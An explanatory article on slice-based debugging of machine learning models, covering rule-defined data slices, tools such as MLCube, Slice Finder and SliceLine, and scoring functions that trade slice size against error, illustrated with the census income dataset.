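# Slice-Based Model Debugging and the Limits of Simple Rules

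## Data slices and the errors that averages hide

Slice-based model debugging looks for groups of cases on which a machine learning model makes unusually many errors, and describes each group with a short rule, such as "married AND aged 45 to 65". A machine learning model is a program that has learned from past cases to predict something about new ones, such as whether a chest X-ray shows an enlarged heart or whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Developers usually judge a model by a single average over a set of test cases. That average can look good even when the model does badly on some group of people or images, and it doesn't show which group.

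Rules make slice-based debugging appealing, but they also cause its main difficulty. Anyone can read a short rule, but it may identify where a model fails and not why. A longer rule can match the failures more exactly, but it covers few cases and is harder to trust and use.

### Rules, slices and losses

Slice-based debugging uses a table of data. Each row is an example, such as a person, an image or a loan application. Each feature, a recorded fact such as age or education, has its own column. Another column holds the label, which is the true answer the model should predict.

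A condition is one test of one feature, such as "education = Masters" or "age from 20 to 30". Conditions joined by AND form a conjunction, and an example satisfies the conjunction only if it passes every test. A rule's length is the number of conditions in it. A slice is the set of all examples in the dataset that satisfy a rule. Its size is the number or share of examples in it, and its counterpart is everything else in the dataset. The rule "sex = male AND education = Masters" has length two, and the counterpart of its slice contains all the women and the men with any other level of education. Slices can overlap, so a married man with a doctorate belongs to the slices for men, married people, doctorate holders and every combination of these. Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018) define slices this way in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, and their program, Slice Finder, searches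 for weak slices automatically.

Loss is a number that measures how wrong the model is on an example. The simplest version is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, and its average is the error rate. Chung and colleagues use log loss, which also takes account of how confident the model was. If the model gave probability p to the answer that turned out to be true, then

loss = −ln(p)

A model's log loss on an example is 0.11 if it gave the true answer a 90% chance, 0.693 if it gave 50%, and 2.30 if it gave 10%, so confident mistakes add the most loss. A useful reference point is 0.693, the average log loss of a model that answers fifty-fifty every time.

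### The census example

Much of the work on slices uses *Adult* (1996), a dataset of American incomes from the UCI Machine Learning Repository. It describes 48,842 people by 14 features, including age, education, occupation, marital status and sex. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The documentation gives the source only as the 1994 census database. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) traced the records to the Current Population Survey, a monthly household survey by the US Census Bureau, and counted more than 300 papers on algorithmic fairness that had used the dataset.

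Chung and colleagues trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on this data and reported its log loss over about 30,000 people. The last column of the table converts each loss into a probability. A model that assigned this probability to the true answer for every person would have the same loss.

| Slice | People | Average log loss | Equivalent probability on the true answer |
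|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 30,000 | 0.35 | 70% |
| Sex = male | 20,000 | 0.41 | 66% |
| Sex = female | 10,000 | 0.22 | 80% |
| Occupation = professional specialty | 4,000 | 0.45 | 64% |
| Education = high school graduate | 9,800 | 0.33 | 72% |
| Education = Bachelors | 5,000 | 0.44 | 64% |
| Education = Masters | 1,600 | 0.49 | 61% |
| Education = Doctorate | 400 | 0.56 | 57% |

A developer who saw only the model's overall loss of 0.35, about half the 0.693 of pure guessing, might well accept the model. But the loss is nearly twice as high for men as for women. It also rises with each degree from bachelor's to doctorate, reaching 0.56 for people with doctorates, which is closer to pure guessing than to the overall loss.

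The overall loss hides differences this large because it is an average of the slice losses, weighted by slice size. For men and women, the average is (20,000 × 0.41 + 10,000 × 0.22) / 30,000, or about 0.35. The largest groups dominate such an average, as *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) warns researchers who rely on accuracy over a full sample. The 400 people with doctorates are 1.3% of the data. Predicting all their incomes perfectly would lower the overall loss by less than 0.01, and doubling their loss would raise it by the same amount, so neither change would be noticeable in the overall figure.

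Recent models show the same pattern. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, trained a model to recognize enlarged hearts, using a collection of 223,228 chest X-rays. The model was right on 87% of the test images, but on only 80% of those from patients with edema (fluid in the lungs). *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) criticizes language model leaderboards for rarely reporting results by group.

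### Why rules and not clusters

A developer could also use a clustering program to group examples that resemble each other across many features, then check the model's loss in each cluster. Chung and colleagues decided against this because the members of a cluster may still vary widely on most features, so the developer has to read through them and guess what they have in common. The developer must also choose the number of clusters beforehand, which affects both the size of the groups and how badly the model does on them.

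A rule such as "Education = Doctorate" defines exactly who belongs to a slice. A developer can apply it to next year's data with an ordinary database query, describe it to a colleague in one sentence, or ask whoever collected the data about those people. A clustering program can also assign a new example to the nearest cluster, but the colleague would need the program to do this and still wouldn't know what the examples in the cluster have in common.

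Chung and colleagues also tested k-means, a standard clustering technique, for comparison. It produced large groups on which the model did hardly worse than elsewhere, and sometimes better. This is weak evidence against clustering in general, because k-means grouped the examples by similarity without using the model's errors.

Bissoto and colleagues tested clusters more fairly. They grouped the X-rays using the diagnostic model's predictions and numerical summaries of each image from a second, non-medical model of images and text. Accuracy across the 15 resulting clusters ranged from 0.61 to 0.92, a much wider spread than the 0.80 to 0.94 they found for groups defined by patient and image records. When they described the clusters using those same records, seven of the 15 descriptions included the word "unknown". Two clusters of side-view images had similar descriptions, although the model's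 accuracy differed by six percentage points between them. Clusters can evidently capture failures for which nobody has recorded a feature, which no rule over the recorded features could do, but the developer may then be unable to say what the X-rays in a cluster have in common.

### Three wishes that conflict

A developer wants to find large slices where the model's loss is high and that a short rule can describe. These goals can conflict, as Chung and colleagues show with a made-up dataset of people from several countries. "Country = Germany" is short and covers many people, but a group that broad may not differ much from the rest. "Country = Germany AND gender = male AND age = 30" may have a high loss, but so few people satisfy it that fixing the problem would barely change the model's overall performance.

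Some of this conflict is arithmetic. Adding a condition to a conjunction can remove examples but never add any, so slices shrink or stay the same size as rules grow, while their average loss can rise or fall. Suppose a developer splits the doctorate holders into men and women. The loss of the whole slice is the weighted average of the losses of the two parts, so unless those losses are equal, one part has a higher loss than the whole. A search that maximizes loss alone can therefore nearly always improve its result by adding another condition, and it will tend to end with a handful of people on whom the model happened to be wrong. If the search maximizes size alone, it returns the whole dataset, for which the developer already has the average loss.

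Chung and colleagues ask the user to set a minimum for the gap between a slice and its counterpart. They then put short rules and large slices first. They object to combining loss and size in a single weighted score because it is unclear how much size should count against loss, so a user has no good basis for choosing the weights.

*Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* recommends that researchers define subgroups before validation, based on the decision at stake, rather than search the data for them. This protects them from reading meaning into chance patterns, but it requires them to know which groups to check. Chung and colleagues think practitioners often lack the expertise to name every weak group in advance, even after a long time with the data. The doctorate slice seems a fair example, because a developer worried about discrimination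 would have checked sex and race long before education.

### A readable rule is not yet an explanation

A short rule is easy to read, but it may not explain anything. For example, the loss on the slice "sex = female" is 0.22, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the model has learned more about women's incomes than about men's.

Ding and colleagues point to a more ordinary reason, which is that an income of $50,000 in 1994 was at the 76th percentile for the whole population but at the 89th for women. Most women in the data fall below the cut-off, so "below" is a safe guess for them. Giving every woman an 11% chance of earning more than $50,000 would produce a log loss of about 0.35 on women, the same as the random forest's average over everyone. Giving every person a 24% chance would produce a log loss of 0.55 over the whole population. Accuracy follows the same pattern. A standard logistic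 regression model was right for 92.7% of the women and 85% of people overall, while always answering "below" would be right for about 89% of women and 76% of everyone. The model therefore improved on always answering "below" by about four points for women and nine overall.

Much of the low loss therefore comes from the choice of cut-off. Ding and colleagues trained new models with cut-offs from $6,000 to $70,000, and both accuracy and the measured disparities between groups changed substantially.

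The errors in the doctorate slice are harder to explain, because "Education = Doctorate" fits several possible causes equally well. The model may have seen too few people with doctorates to learn from. Their incomes may depend on something that the table lacks, such as field of study. Or it may simply be unpredictable which of them earn more than $50,000. More examples would help in the first case and a new column in the second, but neither would help in the third.

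In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) treat finding a coherent group of errors and explaining its cause as separate problems. They note that several earlier clustering methods only find the group. Other methods also describe it in words, but the description usually comes from a second model that has no connection to how the model under test reached its answers, so it may read well and still be wrong about the cause.

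### Ancestors in data mining

Analysts searched tables for unusual groups long before anyone applied the idea to a model's mistakes. The closest precursor is subgroup discovery, which Klösgen and Wrobel defined in the late 1990s. *Supervised Descriptive Rule Discovery* (Kralj Novak, Lavrač and Webb, 2009) describes the task as finding subgroups of a population that are as large as possible and in which a property of interest is distributed most unusually.

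Kralj Novak and colleagues give a toy example of 14 survey respondents, five of whom disapprove of a proposal. The rule "sex = male" covers seven people, four of whom disapprove. "Marital status = single AND sex = male" covers only three, but all three disapprove. They regard either rule as potentially useful, depending on the application. Replacing "disapproves" with "the model was wrong about this person" turns the exercise into a search for slices. Subgroup discovery involved this tension between size and exactness from the start, along with a preference for short rules. In the 2015 review *Subgroup Discovery*, Atzmueller remarks that people commonly find simpler patterns easier to understand.

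Subgroup discovery usually concerns a fact about the world, such as who has heart disease. Slice-based debugging instead concerns one model's errors, so the weak slices may change when a developer retrains the model.

Frequent itemset mining provided a way to limit the search. *Mining Association Rules between Sets of Items in Large Databases* (Agrawal, Imielinski and Swami, 1993) introduced it for shopping data. An itemset is a combination of goods, and its support is the number of purchases that contain it, which corresponds to the size of a slice. A year later, Agrawal and Srikant's *Fast Algorithms for Mining Association Rules* presented a faster algorithm based on the fact that every part of a frequent combination must also be frequent. If too few customers buy tires, the algorithm doesn't need to count those who buy both tires and car accessories. Similarly, once a slice is too small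 to matter, a program can skip every longer rule that adds conditions to it.

The data cube comes from database research. *Data Cube* (Gray, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 1997) proposed it as a single operation for computing totals over every combination of chosen columns. In the paper's example, a dealer sold 290 Chevrolets, 90 in 1994 and 200 in 1995. Of the 90, 50 were black and 40 were white. Analysts "drill down" to finer totals by adding a condition to a rule, and "roll up" to coarser ones by removing a condition. With average loss in place of sales, the cube becomes a table of slice losses much like the one for the census data. The analyst still has to decide which figures to look at, and six columns already allow 64 groupings.

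## Exploring slices by hand with MLCube

Kahng, Fang and Chau (2016), in *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Results using Data Cube Analysis*, adapted the data cube for debugging models. Their framework, MLCube, calculates how well a model does on slices that the user defines, and MLCube Explorer displays the results interactively. They wanted to give developers something between a single overall accuracy, which is too coarse to explain why one model outperforms another, and a list of individual examples, which is too long to read.

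### From sales to accuracy

Some of the totals in a data cube leave one or more columns open, and Gray and colleagues mark an open column with the word ALL. Their Chevrolet sales, split by year and color, make a small cube:

| Color | 1994 | 1995 | ALL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 50 | 85 | 135 |
| White | 40 | 115 | 155 |
| ALL | 90 | 200 | 290 |

Each cell corresponds to a rule. The 50 belongs to "color = black AND year = 1994", the 135 to "color = black", and the 290 to a rule with no conditions, which covers every sale. Adding a third column, such as the make of car, turns the table into a stack of tables, hence the name "cube".

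If a program fills in all the cells beforehand, it can answer any later question by looking up a number. The drawback is the number of cells. Sundararajan and Yan (2017) point out in *A Simple and Efficient MapReduce Algorithm for Data Cube Materialization* that with n columns, each row of data can count toward as many as 2^n cells, because every column can either keep the row's value or stay open. They built such a cube at Google to help explain changes in the company's revenue. With 14 columns of data, the cube had 35 billion cells and took 400 machines 54 minutes to compute.

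The cells can hold accuracy instead of sales. The program should store the number of right answers and the number of examples in each cell, then add these counts to find the accuracy of a combined group. Averaging the cells' accuracies can give the wrong answer when the cells differ in size. Kahng and colleagues also suggest AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. The program can't calculate a combined group's AUC from the AUCs of its two parts, because the combined group also contains pairs with one example from each part.

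### What goes into MLCube

Kahng and colleagues explain MLCube using models that predict whether someone will click on an advertisement next to their search results. Each row of data records one occasion on which a search engine showed an ad to a user. MLCube keeps five tables about these occasions:

- raw attributes, such as the user's age, the search query and the ad's title
- features, which the developer's code computes from the raw attributes, such as the number of words in the title
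- labels, which record whether the user clicked
- the model's scores, such as 0.75
- the model's predictions, which turn each score into a yes or no

MLCube joins the tables using each row's unique ID, so a single rule can draw on all of them. One example in the paper selects ads with "car" in the title (a raw attribute), wording that closely matches the query (a computed feature) and a click from the user (the label). Raw attributes are useful in rules because developers often understand them better than the features their code derives from them.

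Conditions on labels and predictions need care, however. A developer can't apply a rule containing "label = 1" to new ads, because nobody yet knows who will click. A rule such as "label = 1 AND prediction = 0" always has an accuracy of zero, because it is just the definition of a false negative.

For each slice, MLCube computes the size, the share of positive examples (here, clicks), the model's accuracy and, if the user is comparing two models, the difference between their accuracies. The share of positives helps a developer interpret the accuracy. In the census data, for instance, it would show that high accuracy on women is easy to reach.

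### What MLCube computes in advance

Users can write any rule, with any numerical threshold, so MLCube can't compute every possible slice beforehand. It computes only part of the cube, which it restricts in two ways.

By default, MLCube includes only those categorical features that have few enough values. This leaves out features like user ID, which may have millions of values, although the user can add a row for a particular value by hand. MLCube also cuts selected numerical features into ranges, such as titles of three to five words, which can hide narrow failures. If a model fails only on four-word titles, the row for three to five words mixes those failures with the model's better results on three- and five-word titles.

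The other restriction is a maximum of four dimensions, so a precomputed rule can test at most four features. With 25 features, each row could count toward 2^25 cells (about 33.6 million) without this limit, but only 15,276 with it. Kahng and colleagues adopted the limit for speed, but it also keeps the rules short enough to read. However, the precomputed cube can't isolate a failure that takes five conditions to describe.

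### The Explorer screen

MLCube Explorer starts with a row for every slice of length one, such as "position = 3". Each row shows the slice's size, its share of clicks, the spread of the model's scores and the accuracy of one or two models. The user can sort the rows by any of these measures or add a row for a new rule.

A matrix to the right of the rows covers pairs of conditions, such as "age group = 1 AND position = 3". Each cell contains a circle, which is larger for slices with more examples. The circle is yellow if model A is more accurate and green if model B is, and its color is darker when the difference is larger. The matrix shows where the two models differ, but a slice on which both do equally badly gets a pale circle. To find shared weaknesses, the user has to read the accuracy column or choose another measure for the matrix.

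When a user clicks on a row, Explorer drills down into it by adding the row's condition to every other row and cell. The rows then show slices with two conditions, and the matrix shows slices with three. A second drill-down would bring the matrix to four conditions, the limit of the precomputed cube.

Explorer shows the size of each slice but doesn't test whether a difference could be due to chance. In the paper's screenshot, model A is right on 66.7% of ads with titles of 21 to 23 words, and model B on 88.9%. A slice of nine ads would give these figures if A got six right and B got eight, and the gap would then be only two ads.

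### The missing ages

Kahng and colleagues demonstrate Explorer with a story about Jane, a fictional engineer at a search engine company who wants to improve a model that predicts clicks. The story uses real data from soso.com, a search engine run by the Chinese company Tencent. Competitors in the 2012 KDD Cup, a data mining contest, used the same data.

Jane notices in the rows that the existing model does distinctly worse on "user_age_group = 0" than on the other age groups, which run from 1 to 6. She checks how the code defines the groups and finds that it assigns 0 when a user's age is missing. Because the model treats the age group as a number, it handles users of unknown age as a group just below group 1. Jane thinks this may explain the poor accuracy, so she redefines the age group as a categorical feature, which makes missing age a separate category rather than the lowest number.

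The slice located the fault, but Jane had to read the code to find the cause. A better label might have made that unnecessary. The screenshot lists the values of gender as "null", "male" and "female", so the row with missing values is obvious. If the code had treated age the same way, the weak row would have been "user_age_group = null". That rule is as short as "user_age_group = 0" and describes the same people, but it also shows that the data is missing.

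Jane's diagnosis is plausible, but the story doesn't establish it. The existing model is a boosted tree, which combines many decision trees. Decision trees split numbers at thresholds, so a single split at "age group below 1" would separate the missing ages from the rest. Coding them as 0 should therefore harm a tree less than it would harm a logistic regression, which multiplies the age group by a fixed weight. People with no recorded age may also be harder to predict for some other reason, such as the search engine having less information about them in general, and recoding their age wouldn't help with that.

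Jane compares the old boosted tree with a logistic regression that has additional features. The new model is more accurate overall and improves significantly on age group 0, but this could be due to the coding of age, the other features or the different type of model. Retraining the boosted tree with only the age feature changed would have tested the diagnosis.

Jane then drills down into age group 0. Most of the new model's advantage there comes from ads whose titles have little in common with the search query, and the advantage shrinks as the titles become more similar to the query. She now has a longer and more exact description of where the models differ, but she doesn't know why they differ. The story ends with her deciding to build more models with different features and settings.

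Kahng and colleagues wrote the scenario to illustrate the tool and left user studies for later work. The scenario shows that Explorer can make such a fault visible, but not how often real engineers would notice one or diagnose it correctly. Divisi is a later tool for exploring slices, and its designers did study how people used it.

### Other tools in which the user picks the slices

With TensorFlow Model Analysis, a Google library, developers list their slices in a configuration file. According to the TensorFlow documentation, listing the feature "country" creates a slice for every country, while listing "country" and "city" together creates one for every combination, which "may be expensive". As in MLCube, rules can use raw or transformed features, and developers can compare a baseline model with other candidates. The library is well suited to checking the same groups after each model update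 because developers can reuse the file.

Google Research's *Facets* is for examining datasets rather than a model's errors. The project's guide, reproduced by the software directory Ecosyste.ms, describes its two displays. Facets Overview summarizes each feature and highlights problems such as a high proportion of missing values. Running it on the raw data might have led Jane to the missing ages before she trained any model. Once her code had replaced them with zeros, Overview would no longer have counted them as missing. Facets Dive displays up to tens of thousands of individual examples, which the user can arrange and filter by their features.

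Manifold, a tool from Uber, lets the user start from the model's errors. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) describe a process in which the user selects a suspicious group of examples, looks for features that distinguish it, and then changes the model to test the explanation. They note that these features may not be the cause of the errors, so the final test, which Jane never runs on her age feature, is essential.

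*Open Sourcing Manifold, a Visual Debugging Tool for Machine Learning* (Li, 2020) announced the public release of Manifold, which several product teams at Uber had already used. According to the guide on Ecosyste.ms, this version uses k-means to group examples by the model's loss on each one. The user chooses which groups to compare, and Manifold ranks the features by how much their values differ between the groups. The top features may be related to the errors, but the user still has to turn them into a rule.

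Of these three tools, only TensorFlow Model Analysis shows clear signs of recent maintenance. Ecosyste.ms recorded a change to its code on June 2, 2026, but new versions have become less frequent. The piwheels page *tensorflow-model-analysis* lists 13 releases for 2021 and three for 2024. The Facets repository is now a read-only archive, and its code last changed in May 2023. Manifold's repository was still open in May 2025, and its latest change at that point was from February 2025.

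### Looking where one expects trouble

All these tools depend to some extent on the user's guesses about where a model might fail. TensorFlow Model Analysis depends on them most, because it computes results only for the slices listed in its configuration file. If the file for the census model left out education, the tool would not report results for the doctorate slice.

MLCube Explorer requires less guesswork for short rules. Jane could have spotted age group 0 without thinking about age, because Explorer lists every slice of length one for the features it includes, and its matrix shows the pairs. For longer rules, she has to choose where to drill down. The five main features in the screenshot produce 29 slices of length one, 323 of length two, 1,711 of length three and 4,272 of length four.

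Drilling down only into rows that already look bad can miss a weak slice, because it may lie inside broader slices that look fine. Sundararajan and Yan had this difficulty with Google's revenue, where a small segment could change sharply while the larger segments containing it did not. In an extreme case, suppose ads have three yes-or-no features and every combination is equally common. The model is right 95% of the time when an even number of the features are "yes", and 75% of the time when an odd number are. Every slice of one or two conditions then has an accuracy of exactly 85%, the same as the whole dataset, so Jane would see no reason to drill into any of them. Real failures rarely cancel out this exactly, but even partial cancellation can make a row look ordinary.

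The number of slices grows exponentially, so Chung and colleagues concluded that nobody could examine them all by hand, and they designed Slice Finder to show the user only a handful.

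## Scoring a slice by error, effect size and coverage

A program needs a score to rank thousands of slices and pick out a handful. The scores in use weigh a slice's size against its errors in different ways, and the choice of score can change which slice ranks worst.

Suppose a model makes 1,000 errors on 10,000 cases, an overall error rate of 10%. Three of its slices, which don't overlap, look like this:

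| Slice | Cases | Errors | Error rate in slice | Error rate in counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,000 | 600 | 15% | 6.7% |
| B | 500 | 200 | 40% | 8.4% |
| C | 100 | 60 | 60% | 9.5% |

The model is slightly weak on the large group A and wrong on most of the tiny group C. The loss in this example is 0 or 1, so the average loss is the error rate.

### Error gap and divergence

The simplest score is the error gap:

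error gap = average loss in slice − average loss in counterpart

The gap is 8.3 percentage points for A, 31.6 for B and 50.5 for C, so C ranks as the worst slice.

Some programs compare the slice with the whole dataset instead. Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis (2021), in *Identifying Biased Subgroups in Ranking and Classification*, call this difference divergence, and their tool DivExplorer is built around it:

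divergence = average outcome in slice − average outcome in whole dataset

If the outcome is the loss, the divergence is 5 points for A, 30 for B and 50 for C. It is smaller than the error gap because it compares the slice with the whole dataset, which includes the slice. If f is the slice's share of the data, the divergence is (1 − f) times the gap.

Whether a slice is compared with the whole dataset or with its counterpart (everyone outside the slice) hardly matters for small slices, but it can change the order of large ones. In the census data, the model's log loss is 0.10 above the overall figure for people in professional occupations and 0.06 above it for men, so the professional slice ranks as worse. When each slice is compared with its counterpart, men rank as worse, with a gap of 0.19 against about 0.12, because their counterpart consists entirely of women, on whom the model's loss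 is low.

Pastor and colleagues let the user choose any numeric outcome for the divergence formula, not just a loss, and the program ignores cases to which that outcome doesn't apply. For the false positive rate, for example, the program ignores every case whose true label is positive, then counts 1 for each remaining case that the model classified as positive and 0 for the others.

One test used COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants with scores for their risk of reoffending. The risk score wrongly flagged 9% of defendants who didn't reoffend. Among those who were men under 25 with more than three prior offenses, it wrongly flagged 68%, a divergence of 59 points. The same slice has a divergence of −34 points for the false negative rate, so it is among the worst slices for false positives but better than average for false negatives. Anyone scoring slices therefore has to decide first which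 kind of mistake matters.

Divergence also has a ceiling. The risk score missed 70% of defendants who reoffended, so no slice's miss rate can be more than about 30 points higher than the overall rate. The top three slices all reach this limit, so they have the same divergence.

### Effect size

Chung and colleagues divide the error gap by the spread of the losses:

effect size = √2 × (loss in slice − loss in counterpart) / √(variance in slice + variance in counterpart)

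The variance is the average squared distance of the losses from their mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. The √2 has the same effect as averaging the two variances instead of adding them, so an effect size of 1 means that the mean losses of the slice and its counterpart differ by about one standard deviation.

When each loss is 0 or 1, the variance is the error rate multiplied by one minus the error rate. The variance is therefore 0.24 for B and 0.077 for its counterpart, so B's effect size is √2 × 0.316 / √0.317, or about 0.79. A's is 0.27 and C's is 1.25, so C again ranks first. Chung and colleagues cite a rule of thumb from the statistician Jacob Cohen, in which an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium, 0.8 large and 1.3 very large.

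By that standard, all the effects in their census table are small. The doctorate slice has the largest, at 0.33, followed by men at 0.28 and people with master's degrees at 0.23.

A slice's size affects this score only indirectly, through the counterpart, so a few cases that the model got wrong by chance can outrank every other slice. In the example, three such cases would have an effect size of about 4.2, more than three times C's. Slice Finder therefore also applies a significance test and, among slices that pass, prefers short rules and large slices.

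### Error coverage and weighted relative accuracy

Error coverage is a slice's share of all the errors:

error coverage = errors in slice / errors in whole dataset

A now comes first with 60%, followed by B with 20% and C with 6%. In *Divisi*, Sivaraman, Li and Perer (2025) include error coverage, which they also call recall, among their tool's scores.

Error coverage alone has the opposite fault to effect size. The whole dataset always scores 100%, and any broad slice scores high even if the model performs well on it. In the census table, high school graduates account for about 31% of the total log loss and people with doctorates for 2%, although the model does slightly better on high school graduates than it does on average.

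Error coverage is informative when a developer compares it with the slice's size. Sivaraman and colleagues trained their own model on the census data and looked at married people with no capital gains or losses. This slice contains 38% of the people and has an error rate of 25.3%, compared with 11.6% overall, so it contains about 83% of the errors.

Weighted relative accuracy makes this comparison in a single number:

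weighted relative accuracy = f × (error rate in slice − overall error rate)

*Expert-Guided Subgroup Discovery* (2011) describes weighted relative accuracy as a trade-off between a rule's generality and its relative accuracy. Multiplying a slice's score by the number of cases in the dataset gives the number of errors the slice has beyond what it would have at the overall error rate. In a dataset of 10,000 cases, slices A, B and C score 0.020, 0.015 and 0.005, so they have 200, 150 and 50 excess errors.

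Whether this is the right score depends partly on the remedy. If a developer can bring any one slice down to the average error rate with the same effort, A is the best choice because fixing it removes the most errors. If the remedy is to have a person check every prediction in the slice, larger slices take more work. Checking C would then catch 60 errors per 100 cases, compared with 15 for A.

Weighted relative accuracy belongs to a larger family of scores, whose general form appears in *Robust subgroup discovery* (2021). With q for the exponent and the error rate as the outcome, it is

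score = f^q × (error rate in slice − overall error rate)

An exponent q of 1 gives weighted relative accuracy, and an exponent of 0 ignores size and gives the divergence. Slice C ranks first when q is below about 0.32, B when it is between 0.32 and 0.86, and A when it is higher.

### SliceLine's score

SliceLine is a program that searches for the highest-scoring slices in large datasets. Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, subtract a penalty for small size from a reward for high error:

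score = α × (slice error / mean error − 1) − (1 − α) × (n / slice size − 1)

Here n is the number of cases in the dataset, and α is a weight between 0 and 1 that the user sets. The whole dataset always scores 0. At α = 0.95, the setting in most of their experiments, B's score is 0.95 × (4 − 1) − 0.05 × (20 − 1), or 1.90. A scores 0.40 and C scores −0.20. The different scores therefore choose three different winners:

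| Score | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error gap | 8.3 points | 31.6 points | 50.5 points | C |
| Divergence | 5 points | 30 points | 50 points | C |
| Effect size | 0.27 | 0.79 | 1.25 | C |
| Error coverage | 60% | 20% | 6% | A |
| Weighted relative accuracy | 0.020 | 0.015 | 0.005 | A |
| SliceLine, α = 0.95 | 0.40 | 1.90 | −0.20 | B |

SliceLine returns only slices that score above zero and, by default, contain at least 32 cases and at least 1% of the total. Slice C is just large enough, but its negative score rules it out.

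### What α does

Chung and colleagues' objection to weighted scores applies less to SliceLine, because α has a fairly simple meaning, though the formula hides it.

Let c be the slice's error coverage. The slice's error rate divided by the overall rate is then c/f. A, for example, has 60% of the errors in 40% of the data, so its error rate is 1.5 times the average. A slice scores above zero if

α(c/f − 1) > (1 − α)(1/f − 1)

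Multiplying both sides by f and dividing by α gives

c > f + ((1 − α)/α)(1 − f)

If errors were spread evenly, a slice's error coverage would equal f, its share of the data. The rest of the right-hand side is the extra coverage SliceLine requires. For very small slices, f is close to zero, so the total requirement is close to (1 − α)/α. The weight α therefore sets a minimum share of all errors that any slice must contain, however small the slice is and however badly the model does on it. The next table shows the error coverage that slices of different sizes must exceed.

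| α | Slice with 1% of cases | Slice with 5% of cases | Slice with 40% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 67% | 68% | 80% |
| 0.95 | 6.2% | 10% | 43% |
| 0.99 | 2.0% | 6.0% | 41% |

C contains 6.0% of the errors and needs more than 6.2% for a positive score, so three more errors would have been enough. To see slices with as little as 2% of the errors, users need an α of at least 1/1.02, or about 0.98. A scores highest when α is between 0.75 and 0.875, B between 0.875 and about 0.976, and C above that. Below 0.75, none of the three scores above zero.

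If a model's overall error rate is high, a small slice may be unable to score above zero even when the model gets every case in it wrong. At α = 0.95, a slice with 1% of the cases needs an error rate more than 6.2 times the average to score above zero, which is impossible if the model is wrong on over 16.1% of all cases.

The same thing happens to the doctorate slice in the census data, with log loss in place of errors. It has the largest effect size in the table, but SliceLine's formula gives it a score of −3.13 at α = 0.95, compared with 0.14 for "sex = male". The doctorate slice would score above zero only if α exceeded about 0.992.

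At α = 0.5 the requirement becomes c > 1, which no slice can meet. Sagadeeva and Boehm nevertheless describe this setting as balanced and write that a slice with twice the relative error and half the size of another gets exactly the same score. The formula contradicts this. At α = 0.5 it simplifies to

score = (c − 1) / 2f

Halving a slice's size and doubling its error rate leaves the error coverage c unchanged but halves f, so the score doubles. A scores −0.5, and a slice with 2,000 cases and the same 600 errors scores −1.0. The two scores are equal only if each slice contains every error, which makes both zero.

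The pseudocode in the SliceLine paper lists α = 0.5 among its inputs, but at that value the program would return no slices, because it requires scores to be positive. The open-source SliceLine package uses a default of 0.6, at which a slice needs more than two-thirds of all the errors to score above zero. The married slice from Divisi would just pass, but few models have errors that concentrated.

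### Keeping the trade-off open

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Subgroup Discovery at Every Support Threshold*, object to using any single score because it commits the user to a particular trade-off between size and deviation. They also show that weighting by size doesn't make small samples reliable. In a simulation, they compared a truly unusual group with a larger group drawn at random from the background population. With 30 cases from the unusual group, a size-weighted score still ranked the random group first in more than 20% of trials. The random group looked slightly unusual by chance, and the score magnified that deviation because the group was larger.

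They propose finding the most unusual group at every minimum size and letting the user choose from the results. In the running example, a developer would see C at a minimum of 100 cases and could then see how quickly the error rate falls as the minimum rises.

However, the best group at a given size usually isn't a single conjunction. Yang and colleagues prove that if the data divides into uniform regions, the best group consists of whole regions plus at most part of one more. Suppose A, B and C are such regions and the developer wants at least 500 cases. B alone has an error rate of 40%, but a group made up of all of C plus 400 cases from B has a rate of 44%. Describing that group takes two rules joined by OR, and probably another condition to pick out part of B, so gaining the extra four points makes the description considerably harder to read.

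Divisi also leaves the trade-off to the user, but keeps the rules as conjunctions. Its users can give different weights to error rate, error coverage, size and rule simplicity, and the list reorders immediately. They can see which slices stay near the top under several reasonable choices of weights, though not which weights are right.

### Errors that no model could avoid

These scores all measure how often or how badly a model fails, but not whether another model could do better. If the outcomes in B are close to random given the available features, its 40% error rate may be the lowest any model can achieve.

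Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, divide a group's expected error into noise, bias and variance:

- Noise is the error that would remain even with the best possible predictions from the available features. Only new features can reduce it.
- Bias comes from a type of model that can't represent the real pattern, such as a straight line fitted to a curve.
- Variance comes from the accidents of a particular training sample, and more training data usually reduces it.

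They applied this to men and women in the census data. Their random forest's error rates for the two groups differed by 8.5 percentage points, plus or minus 6.9. They estimated the noise from how often people with similar features had different incomes, which put the unavoidable error at 10% to 19% for men and 4% to 7% for women. Noise alone could therefore account for a difference of 3 to 15 points, enough to explain the whole gap.

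These estimates are uncertain, however. Another technique in the same paper gave a range of 0.1% to 4% for the noise for men, which doesn't overlap with the first range. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that noise is hard to estimate when there are many features, and that no method is guaranteed to converge on the right answer without further assumptions about the data.

They also retrained the model on samples of increasing size and extrapolated the results. The random forest missed about 45% of the high-earning women and 39% of the high-earning men. They estimated that unlimited training data would narrow this gap from 6 points to about 4, while the gap in false positives, where men fare worse, would stay at about 8 points. More data of the same kind therefore wouldn't help much with either gap. A different type of model might still help, since the extrapolation can't separate noise from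 the model's bias.

Unequal performance across groups doesn't by itself show that something is wrong with a model. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even the best possible model will generally perform differently across groups if the groups themselves differ. Suppose the same symptoms imply the same risk of disease in young and old patients, but more of the old patients have ambiguous symptoms. The best possible model would then make more errors on the old patients. Pfohl and colleagues recommend adjusting for such differences, which here would mean comparing young and old patients with similar symptoms.

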